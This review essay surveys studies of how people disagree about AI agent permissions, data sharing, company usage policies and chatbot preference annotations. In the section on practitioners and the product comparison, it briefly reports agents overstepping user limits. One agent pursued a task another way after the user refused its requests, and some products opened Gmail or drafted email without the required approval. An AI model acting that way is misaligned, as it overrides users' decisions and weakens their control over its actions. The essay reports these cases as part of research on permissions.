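Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 203 US participants a narrower question: which personal data may an assistant share with which tool? Participants worked through 20 permission scenarios each, covering matters such as travel, health and finance. For each piece of data, they chose one of four answers. They could share it or refuse, and could either make that decision permanent ("always" or "never") or have the assistant check with them again on the next occasion.

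This scale separates the current decision from the rule for future ones. Two people who both want the assistant to ask next time can therefore give different answers about what it should do now. Yan's experiment offered only the single option "ask", which hid this difference.

Participants were again reluctant to set a lasting rule. They chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, and left more than half to be decided again next time. Answers varied widely by context. Participants chose "always" for 55.6% of entertainment requests and "never" for 2.9%, compared with 22.2% and 16.9% for finance. Answers also varied within a context. When planning travel, participants chose "always" for 43.9% of requests involving their calendar but only 17.8% of those involving their cloud drive, which in these scenarios held documents such as passport scans.

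How much people differed depended heavily on the type of data. The researchers report a standard deviation for each type, and if they scored each answer as sharing (1) or not sharing (0), we can use it to calculate the probability that two people agree. If a fraction p of the answers are "sharing", the variance is p(1 − p) and the probability of agreement is 1 − 2p(1 − p), or one minus twice the variance.

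| Type of data | Standard deviation | Two people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Account credentials | 0.498 | 50% |
| Passport documents | 0.485 | 53% |
| Bank account details | 0.478 | 54% |
| Travel destination | 0.259 | 87% |
| Movie preferences | 0.246 | 88% |
| Music listening history | 0.125 | 97% |

Wu and colleagues emphasise agreement, noting that 69.7% of pairs who answered the same requests had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. But people agree most about data that could do them little harm. For passwords and passports, one person's answer barely helps predict another's.

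Some of this disagreement is about facts. Participants also selected the data they thought each task required, and the researchers compared their selections with a list of what the tools needed. Participants refused to share an unnecessary item 62.5% of the time when they recognized that it was unnecessary, but shared it about 78% of the time when they thought the task required it. Two people with the same attitude to privacy could give opposite answers if one believes that booking a domestic flight requires a passport number.

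Other differences seem to be personal and fairly stable, since the researchers could predict people's new decisions from their past ones. Their system gives a language model a person's earlier answers, along with recommendations based on the choices of similar people.

| What the system knew about the person | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Background and stated attitudes, but no past decisions | 66.9% |
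| Also decisions on 1 to 4 queries | 77.7% |
| Also decisions on 4 to 16 queries | 85.1% |

A program that always predicted "share" would be right 69.3% of the time, because 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test data were to share. Age, education and attitudes to privacy therefore predicted no better than that baseline. The improvement came from people's own decisions, which would not have helped if everyone had answered at random around a common average. This shows that people were consistent within one session of about 18 minutes, but not whether they would be over weeks.

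The 85.1% accuracy also comes from the easier part of the problem, because the researchers tested only "always" and "never" answers and dropped every case in which somebody wanted the assistant to ask next time. Even then, the system would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had said "never". Restricting it to high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4% but left 74.1% of requests for the person to decide.

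Some people were much harder to predict than others. The system's average accuracy was 97.6% for the best-predicted fifth of participants and 69.7% for the worst-predicted fifth. It did no better than chance for one participant, who shared freely in travel and health but usually refused in finance and shopping.

### People who use agents at work

Software practitioners are closer to being operators, because they set limits for agents that act on their own machines. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The researchers asked about general habits, so the practitioners, unlike Yan's participants, were not all judging the same actions.

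| Permission | Would never grant it |
|---|---|
| Access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Full administrator rights on the machine | 56.1% |
| Deleting files | 23.4% |

More than half of the respondents treat the first three as absolute limits, but a large minority do not. People in that minority may still be strict, since someone who would refuse administrator rights nine times in ten could truthfully leave that box unticked. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant access if the agent could only read and not change anything.

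Working habits varied as much as the limits. Among respondents, 20.6% approve requests by default, while 22.4% want the agent to ask each time. Some interviewees barred agents from using Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code, although GitHub's coding agent uses it routinely. The same person may also apply different rules in different settings, as 30.8% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects.

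People's approvals may not reliably show what they want. About a third of respondents (33.6%) had become less careful about requests over time, and interviewees described clicking through familiar prompts or skipping review to meet a deadline. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise against treating repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference.

Refusals can also be ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several requests, but the agent continued another way. A user who refuses might mean "do not read this password file" or "do not attempt anything that needs my password", so two people who click the same button may have different constraints in mind. The survey respondents were recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views about permissions may be over-represented.

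Records of real use show a similar division. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most prompts probably concern routine commands, so the 97% approval rate is weak evidence of how users would judge a contentious one. Anthropic interprets the rate as a sign that users approve prompts reflexively, and it published the figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check.

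Experience with a tool may account for some of the differences. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of the same agent approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for people who have used it for roughly 750 sessions. Either people relax as they gain experience, or those who were relaxed from the start use the agent more.

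### Rules that companies set

Companies make different choices even for similar agents. For *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), Michael and Roesner tried out five products from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026.

| Agent | How it handled permissions |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Required approval for every action that its permissions covered, with no way to grant it in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail there without asking |
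| Codex (OpenAI) | Asked the user by default, with an optional automatic reviewer |
| Claude chatbot (Anthropic) | Offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval", but sometimes created an email draft under the last of these without asking |
| Claude Cowork (Anthropic) | Asked for access to folders, but gave the user no way to withdraw it later within the app |

The two modes of ChatGPT differ from each other as much as any two products from different companies. The comparison describes the products at one point in time, and Anthropic has since made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans.

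Michael and Roesner doubt that any rule fixed for a whole product can suit everybody. Their example is a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. That rule is too strict for a customer of a specialist travel agency and too loose for somebody who never wants an agent to send passport details.

Use policies allow a broader comparison. They limit what customers may do with a model, so they are only indirect evidence of the limits a company would place on an agent. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of five developers in November 2025, using 15 categories of restriction. Anthropic's terms covered all 15, OpenAI's 13, Google's 10, DeepSeek's 8 and xAI's 7. Only four categories appeared in all five: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety and abuse of the platform itself.

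On average, two of these companies match on 63% of the categories. Because most entries are "yes", much of that agreement would occur by chance, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for this, is only 0.11. The low alpha probably exaggerates the real disagreement. The categories come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, which favours those two companies, and a general ban on illegal activity already covers much of what the shorter policies leave out, such as hacking.

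Policies that restrict the same category of use can also differ in scope. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict the use of their models to infer people's emotions, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes. But the OpenAI clause that Davidson and colleagues quote applies only to workplaces and education, whereas Anthropic's has no such limit. A shop that wanted to gauge its customers' moods would therefore fall under Anthropic's clause but not OpenAI's.

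AI developers' usage policies already differed in 2024. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had 6. Nine start-ups prohibited political uses such as campaigning, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Some developers banned sexual content broadly, but Meta and Mistral banned only content related to prostitution or sexual violence.

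Klyman also calculated raw agreement between pairs of developers, counting a restriction that both omit as a match. Anthropic's agreement was below 60% with each of six other developers, including Amazon, whose models Amazon's cloud service distributed. The Technology Innovation Institute and the start-up Together agreed closely, but this was almost inevitable because they had only 6 and 7 of the 127 restrictions. Even if they had banned entirely different things, they would have matched on 114, or 90%.

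Some differences between companies come from the law rather than their preferences. Baidu and DeepSeek had very similar policies in 2024. Both prohibited content that endangers national security or subverts state power, in wording that follows Chinese regulations.

Companies agree much more about protecting themselves. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, read the consumer terms of six AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. All six declined to guarantee the service's accuracy or performance and made users responsible for ensuring that its outputs complied with the provider's rules.

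## How often do people disagree about how a chatbot should answer?

Chatbot developers learn what people want largely by asking annotators to compare finished responses. The annotators do not set rules, but developers train models on their choices, so a disagreement between two annotators can affect a chatbot much as a disagreement between two operators would.

OpenAI reported in 2022 that the annotators who supplied training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and that a second group did so 77% of the time. Also in 2022, Anthropic reported that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. If every comparison divides annotators in the same proportion, a 73% agreement rate means that about 84% of them prefer the same answer in each one.

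Some datasets were released without the individual scores needed to calculate a rate of disagreement. The developers of HelpSteer2 at first released only the average of five annotators' scores, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), and added the individual scores later. An average of 2 could mean that all five people gave a 2, or that they gave 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4. A rate of disagreement also doesn't show why people differed. *Diverging Preferences* traces the differences to unclear requests, tastes in style, attitudes to refusals and mistakes.

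*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a more recent dataset, shows slightly more agreement than InstructGPT's. Annotators compared 1,350 pairs of responses from AI agents with access to private information, and marked whether each response leaked something private or omitted something relevant.

| Judgement | Two annotators agree | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is better | 78.1% | 0.606 |
| Whether a response leaks something | 78.4% | 0.558 |
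| Whether a response omits something | 75.8% | 0.120 |

*PrivacyAlign* attributes the last kappa largely to the rarity of omissions, which annotators marked in only 16.5% of responses. But at these rates, when one annotator marked an omission, a second would have marked it only about 27% of the time. The annotators had not seen the records the agent worked from, so they could spot an omission mainly when the other response included the missing information.

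People agree less when quality is harder to judge. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), annotators picked the better of two research proposals written by language models. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.238, or about 62% raw agreement if the two options were equally popular. Even so, leaving out any one annotator did not change the resulting ranking of the four language models.

### Agreement with a company's rules

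OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. All of them could read English, and roughly a third lived in the US. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values might differ. OpenAI had generated the responses to reflect different opinions about the best answer.

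GPT-5 Thinking, one of the company's own models, ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, which the participants did not read. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on fairness, objectivity and honesty about uncertainty. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

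Agreement with a document is different from agreement among people. Suppose two participants each pick the same response as the model in 80 of 100 pairs.

| Where they depart from the model | Choices on which they agree with each other |
|---|---|
| On the same 20 choices | 100 |
| On 20 choices each, independently | 68 |
| On 20 choices each, with no overlap | 60 |

The 80% figure is compatible with all three. It also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interpreted the Model Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the document leaves a lot open and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. If the model filled the gaps with whatever most people like, the agreement rate would overstate how well the written rules match public opinion.

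How often people agree also depends on which responses they compare. One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef, and 14 participants ranked four answers. Response A listed considerations on both sides, B stressed individual freedom, C defended beef as part of many cultures, and D told people to stop. Thirteen participants preferred A to D, so two participants picked at random would agree on that pair 86% of the time. Seven preferred A to B, six preferred B to A, and one ranked them equally. Two participants picked at random from the 13 with a preference would agree on that pair only 46% of the time. A study that includes more responses like D will therefore find more agreement, even with the same participants.

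In 47% of their assessments, participants said the right response depended on a person's values or culture, and in 29% they said there was a single correct response.

The gap on sexual content may also be weaker evidence of people's considered rules than it seems. Participants judged each set of responses in isolation, so someone could favour a permissive answer to a request for erotica without weighing children's safety. An operator, by contrast, has to consider everyone who might send the request.

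OpenAI used the results to propose changes to the Model Spec, adopting some and rejecting or postponing others. The company focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements among them for later research. It did not ask participants whether the proposed wording matched what they had meant.

### Criteria that people write themselves

The same participants also gave reasons that others can inspect. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), each person ranked the four responses, then rated six criteria that a response might meet on a scale from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the chatbot should meet the criterion, a negative rating meant that it should avoid doing so, and a rating further from zero meant that the participant cared more. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else saw.

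Language models then removed criteria that were vague, irrelevant or self-contradictory, such as an instruction to both be neutral and take a side. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria, or about 15 per prompt.

One prompt was "would universal basic income help the us economy?" Participants broadly wanted arguments on both sides, but their criteria conflict over who should draw the conclusion. Under one criterion, the response should present both sides so that users can decide for themselves. Under another, it should give the positives and negatives so that it can come to "its conclusion". Under a third, the chatbot should stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming. If the evidence were overwhelming, the third criterion would let the chatbot give a verdict, but the first would still leave that to the user.

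Hitzig and colleagues released the full set of criteria along with a much smaller core set. To make the core set, they used language models and human review in three steps:

1. Reword every criterion so that it has a positive weight. "Insults the user", rated −9, becomes "does not insult the user", rated 9.
2. Merge criteria that repeat the same idea and adjust their scores.
3. Select up to four of the highest-rated criteria that are compatible with each other.

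About 95% of prompts ended up with four criteria. For the prompt about basic income, the core set includes giving pros and cons that let users form their own conclusion, but no longer includes the wish for the chatbot to reach a conclusion itself.

This procedure favours dominant views, as Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose 12 participants rate "let the user decide" at 8 and four rate it at −8, for an average of 4. "Reach a conclusion", with the opposite ratings, averages −4, so the first step turns it into "do not reach a conclusion" with a rating of 4. The two constraints now mean much the same thing and can be merged. A response could then get the top score while doing the opposite of what a quarter of the participants wanted.

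Sometimes the core set leaves out both of two conflicting requests. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes one request to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it and another to include relevant Islamic context. Both had positive average ratings, but neither is in the core set, so the chatbot is free to do either.

The full set has a different bias. When a response satisfies a criterion, the criterion adds this amount to its score:

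average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

The researchers add up these amounts and divide by the highest total that any response could achieve. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes 10, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10. People who write their own criteria and feel strongly about them therefore have far more influence than people who only rate the criteria they are shown.

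### Predicting one person and predicting a crowd

Hitzig and colleagues ran a second study to test whether the criteria capture what people want. It used 140 of the prompts and had 982 participants, 297 of them new. Participants ranked three responses to each prompt. One was the crowd's favourite from the first study. A language model had rewritten the other two, one to satisfy up to three more criteria and the other to be generally clearer and more helpful, without reference to the criteria.

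The researchers scored each response by its criteria. Individual participants preferred the higher-scoring of two responses a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt, the scores matched the resulting order on about 75% of pairs.

The gap between 60% and 75% is mostly a result of averaging, since even a score that picks the crowd's favourite misses everyone in the minority. Suppose every pair splits 70–30 and the scores pick the crowd's favourite three times in four. They will then match an individual with probability

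0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.60

which is close to the observed figure. With 70–30 splits, two participants would choose the same winner 58% of the time. This is only a rough estimate of inter-rater agreement, since majorities vary in size and the scores were more reliable for pairs whose scores differed a lot. But it explains how a set of criteria can describe a crowd fairly well and still be a poor guide to what the next person wants.

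The 75% may also overstate how well the criteria work. They did better at ranking three versions of a popular answer than at ranking the original four responses, which reflected different opinions. On those four, the full set matched the crowd's order on 61% of pairs and the core set on 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two studies are hard to compare because they used different kinds of responses.

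In the second study, the full and core sets of criteria ranked the responses in nearly the same order, agreeing on about 90% of pairs. The discarded criteria may still matter, because all three responses were derived from the crowd's favourite, and someone with a minority view may not have wanted to vote for any of them.

### What people ask for in their own words

Rankings and ratings limit people to the options researchers give them. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed 1,500 answers to an open question from an earlier survey, PRISM. The respondents, English-speaking crowdworkers, had to imagine instructing an AI model and write two to five sentences about the traits it should have and the behaviour they did not want. Of the tasks in the chatbot-user studies covered here, this one is closest to what an operator does.

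A researcher coded each answer for about 50 values. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the answers, more than any other value. Usefulness, politeness, safety, and friendliness and support each came up in 21% to 23%.

Disagreement is visible only where some people request something and others reject it. These low percentages do not show that people disagree, because someone who writes only about politeness presumably still does not want to be lied to, and nobody asked for an untruthful chatbot.

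| What the chatbot should do | Want it | Mixed | Reject it | Two people who took a side agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be truthful | 729 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Try to influence users or take a position | 12 | 5 | 265 | 92% |
| Enforce guardrails and social norms | 106 | 18 | 38 | 61% |
| Behave like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 | 53% |

The last column, calculated from the counts, covers only people who raised the subject, and they may hold stronger views than everyone else. These people split almost evenly over whether a chatbot should behave like a human. Some wanted emotional support or a chatbot that sounds like a friend, while others found the idea creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships. Those who mentioned guardrails disagreed over whether they protect people from harm or amount to censorship.

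The 100% figure for truthfulness is also misleading because respondents meant different things by the term. Some wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. Others wanted all sides of an argument so they could judge for themselves, and a few wanted unpopular claims they thought political correctness had suppressed. Two operators could both write "be truthful" and still disagree about whether the chatbot should repeat a fringe theory.

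People do not always choose what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 conversations between PRISM respondents and chatbots and found 12 responses containing factual claims, nine of which had at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda.

Many respondents also wrote conditional rules, such as that a chatbot should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A choice between two responses cannot record that condition, so two annotators who pick different responses may have the same rule in mind and differ only in what they assume the user asked for.

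Some of the apparent variety comes from how the answers were coded. A second person independently coded a tenth of them, and the agreement between the two coders, measured by kappa, was 0.49. They often differed over what counted as friendliness or a request for customisation, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the broad division between contested and uncontested values.

### Differences between groups and inside them

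In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) tested how much people's views depend on their age, sex or ethnicity. If views depended mainly on these characteristics, a developer could reduce disagreement by building a few versions of a chatbot for different groups. For the study, 252 paid raters in the US and India judged 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation, far more than the handful typical of preference datasets. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes the public release of these ratings.

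In one conversation, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to wait. The reply was unsafe according to 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters, so raters disagreed substantially within each group as well as between them.

| Two raters picked at random | Agree on whether the reply was unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both White | 52% |
| Both Black | 56% |
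| One White, one Black | 45% |

These probabilities follow from the percentages above, with "unsure" counted as not unsafe. Matching raters by race raises agreement by only 7 to 11 percentage points. Race accounts for about 11% of the variation in the 48 answers. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation to show how much groups can differ.

Across all the conversations, neither race nor gender alone had a clear effect on the ratings, but some combinations of the two did. The odds that an East Asian woman would rate a conversation unsafe were an estimated 53.5% lower than for a White man, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to see a problem. Estimates for such narrow groups are based on few people, since the study had only 24 Asian raters who were not South Asian. The researchers also report a strong effect of age, but they write in the text that older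 raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in a chart caption that older raters gave fewer "unsafe" ones.

Their statistical models do not isolate how much of the variation demographics explain overall. In the model without expert severity ratings, the characteristics explained 28% of the variation, but those characteristics included the phase of data collection, which had the largest effect and partly reflects the use of different conversations. The researchers also excluded 31 raters as unreliable, in some cases after noticing that they disagreed with others unusually often. This may have removed some sincere dissenters as well as some careless raters.

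*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because all 100 of its US participants rated the same 150 requests to an AI system. They scored how harmful each request was from 0 to 100, without seeing a response. The researchers deliberately included many borderline requests. They also recorded participants' demographics, moral values, empathy and experience of online abuse.

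| Information used to explain the ratings | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Participants' traits | 2.3% |
| Participants' traits and combinations of them | 6.9% |
| Features of the prompt, such as a risk to children | 27.3% |

More educated, male and liberal participants tended to give lower harm ratings, and people with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. Traits could not have explained most of the variation, because much of it comes from some requests being plainly worse than others. Prompt features account for 27.3% of the variation, and traits and their combinations explain only about 9% of the rest. Part of that 9% could be chance, since there were 24 predictors and 100 people. The unexplained variation includes personal differences that the questionnaires missed, inattention, and unmeasured details of the prompts.

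Large samples can make tiny group differences look important. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a study of AI-generated images, found a statistically significant difference between age groups in perceived harm to oneself. Generation Z and Generation X differed most, but the probability that a Generation Z rater would give a higher harm score than a Generation X rater was only 0.503, where 0.5 would mean no difference.

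Group differences in what people request are somewhat larger. In an exploratory analysis, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that men were 12.5 percentage points less likely than other respondents to ask for a friendly or supportive chatbot. People with a graduate degree were about 11 points more likely to ask for truthfulness, and Latin Americans about 13 points less likely. Differences of this size would matter to a developer whose annotators all came from one country or profession, but they would not help much in predicting what any one person in these groups wants.

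*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) also argues that grouping people in general ignores the disagreement within each group, even though members may agree with each other more than the whole population does. Similarly, in the data-sharing experiment by Wu and colleagues, people's past decisions predicted their permissions much better than their backgrounds did.

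## Is the disagreement noise, unclear wording or a difference in values?

Age, race and sex explain little of the disagreement over chatbots. Two people may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because they understood the question differently, or because they want different things. If researchers ask again or define their terms, the results should differ depending on which explanation is right.

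| Source of disagreement | If the same people answer again | If someone defines the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, such as slips or near-ties | They often change their own answers | Little changes |
| Unclear wording | They may repeat their answers or switch readings | Disagreement shrinks |
| Different values | They repeat their answers | Disagreement remains |

Having people repeat the task isn't enough to tell unclear wording from a difference in values. If the two partners in the small office read "important" differently, each may make the same decisions every time. Only defining the word would show whether they want to keep different messages.

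### Ten causes of diverging preferences

*Diverging Preferences* looked for causes of disagreement in two datasets of people's judgments of chatbot responses. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the responses in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored both responses in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers assumed that each annotator preferred the response they scored higher. They called a pair "diverging" if annotators favoured different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were diverging, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2.

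The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories in four classes.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request is underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| | Format | 20% | 32% |
| | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| | The model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
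| | One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

One user told a chatbot to pretend to be a database server. Of the two responses, one described what such a server does, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Another user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and got answers of 356 and 53 words.

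Each column adds up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes. The style rows therefore show only that style contributed to between 38% and 82% of MultiPref's diverging pairs and at least 44% of HelpSteer2's. The researchers report that factors such as length, complexity and underspecified requests influenced more than 75% of disagreements. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' errors.

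The table supports a weaker conclusion. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the prompts and responses, and they agreed moderately with one another about those causes (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2). More importantly, a difference in length between two responses does not show that the annotators hold different, settled views about length. Someone with no firm view might choose the long necklace answer one day and the short one the next, and the pair would still count as a disagreement about length.

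*Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) later tested the "underspecified" category more directly, using 3,580 queries from five datasets that developers use to test chatbots. A language model classified about 18% of the queries as missing essential information and 76% as open-ended, meaning many detailed answers would be valid. The study then gave evaluators context that a user might have supplied, such as whether the person asking if coffee is healthy has high blood pressure.

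With this context, agreement among human evaluators rose by about 3 to 5 percentage points. That is a small gain, especially since the context often also covered the length, format and level of expertise the user wanted, which are the matters of style that dominate the table. Part of the gain may come from more careful reading, because evaluators who had the context began by checking both responses against each item in it.

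### How often people contradict themselves

People change their minds about chatbot responses even when they know exactly what the request meant. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Ten of them returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| Strength of the original preference | Chose the same response again |
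|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Even people who had called one response "much better" did not choose it again about a quarter of the time. Some may have switched to "about the same" rather than to the other response, and ten people are too few for a precise estimate. Still, people overall agreed with their own earlier choices no more often than different annotators agreed with one another in OpenAI's InstructGPT data (73%).

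The best comparison comes from Abercrombie and colleagues, who measured how often annotators agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. Sixteen annotators labelled 50 items for each of four language tasks, then labelled the same items again two weeks later. Two people who were exactly alike would disagree as often as each of them changes their own answer. The last column therefore divides the rate of change by the rate of disagreement to show how much of the disagreement would arise without any stable difference between people.

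| Task | Two people agree | One person repeats their answer | Disagreement that needs no stable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Does this word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

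About three quarters of the disagreement would therefore have occurred among 16 copies of the same person. The estimate is high partly because the researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed on, which tend to be hard. It also counts every sincere change of mind as noise.

Every annotator repeated between 67.5% and 81.5% of their answers, so a few careless people did not cause the inconsistency. The stable differences that remain are not necessarily differences in values. They were largest for whether one sentence follows from another, which researchers usually consider an objective question. People may have different but consistent ideas of what "follows from" means.

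The causes are also hard to tell apart by looking at an item. When two experts labeled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task. This is a reason to be cautious about the causes in *Diverging Preferences*, which researchers identified in a similar way.

People are also inconsistent on moral questions. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who had completed at least three sessions. Six cases appeared twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were least consistent when each patient had several points in their favour. Someone who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time gives the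 same answer on two occasions only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

But some of these changes were probably not noise. If people were only making random slips, their answers should be as similar a week apart as a day apart. Yet when the researchers fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, the predictions of a person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants had come to rely on fewer facts about the patients, while the changes in others showed no clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but a person's choices alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

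The figure was similar in the permission experiment described earlier, where about 75% of outcomes matched what participants had said they wanted. In that experiment, however, the question had become more specific in the meantime.

### Do annotations record preferences at all?

If people contradict themselves this often, perhaps many of their answers do not express a preference in the first place. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered political questions almost at random when asked again months later. They distinguish four kinds of annotation:

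- a non-attitude, where the person has no preference and answers because the task requires it
- a constructed preference, which the person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time
- a measurement artefact, for example when somebody misunderstands the task
- a genuine preference.

They argue that only genuine preferences call for pluralistic methods, which try to serve people with different values. A system that treats non-attitudes as values would represent differences in values that do not exist.

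The researchers' evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave scores out of 100. In one of them, PRISM, they found 683 pairs of similar exchanges that the same person had scored. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%), and in 44 of those the two exchanges were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator had scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

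Non-attitudes made up 25 of the 44 cases (57%), but all 44 were sampled because their scores conflicted, so this doesn't mean that most annotations are non-attitudes. People scored 80% of the similar pairs within 15 points. The result also depends partly on how the cases were classified. Ghafouri and colleagues separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences largely by content, so an unstable score counts as a non-attitude if it is for a greeting and as a constructed preference if it is for a controversial answer. Their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude mostly follows from this definition.

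It is also hard to reconcile with their claim that the problem is worst for value judgements. They say that constructed preferences, the main type on value-laden subjects, carry some information. One annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. That person may have seen the reply as balanced the first time and evasive the second, and could care about both balance and directness.

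The harm ratings in PluriHarms, the second dataset, provide better evidence about values. Three pairs of requests had essentially the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the same person's scores differed by more than 30 points. One participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request worded differently. Three is a small number of pairs from which to estimate a general rate, but such inconsistency would matter to anyone basing a safety rule on such scores.

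Ghafouri and colleagues also found that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. More consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the verdicts became stricter. But someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has much less room to be inconsistent than a more permissive person who uses the whole scale, so filtering by consistency could remove a real point of view along with the noise. The researchers leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

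The repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* can't settle the question either. A 68% repeat rate is what we would see if people had a firm preference in 36% of comparisons and tossed a coin in the rest:

0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68

Suppose people choose at random in nearly two thirds of comparisons and always give the same answer in the rest. When asked twice, they would repeat their choices about as often as people who lean 80–20 towards one response in every comparison. The random choices would be worthless as data, but if people lean 80–20, every choice would carry some information and averaging would recover it. Researchers would have to ask the same people several more times to find out which is closer to the truth.

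Perspectivists, who want AI systems to learn from several viewpoints and not only the majority's, reply that disagreement is information. Xu and Jurgens, who survey this work, accept that some of it is random, citing, for example, research on annotators who choose answers strategically to maximise their pay. They argue that the rest follows patterns that a model can learn. In the studies they review, annotators' moral values influenced what they found offensive more than their geographic or cultural background did, and members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academics. The community members presumably knew better what the words meant, so discarding their labels as noise would have lost knowledge as well as a perspective.

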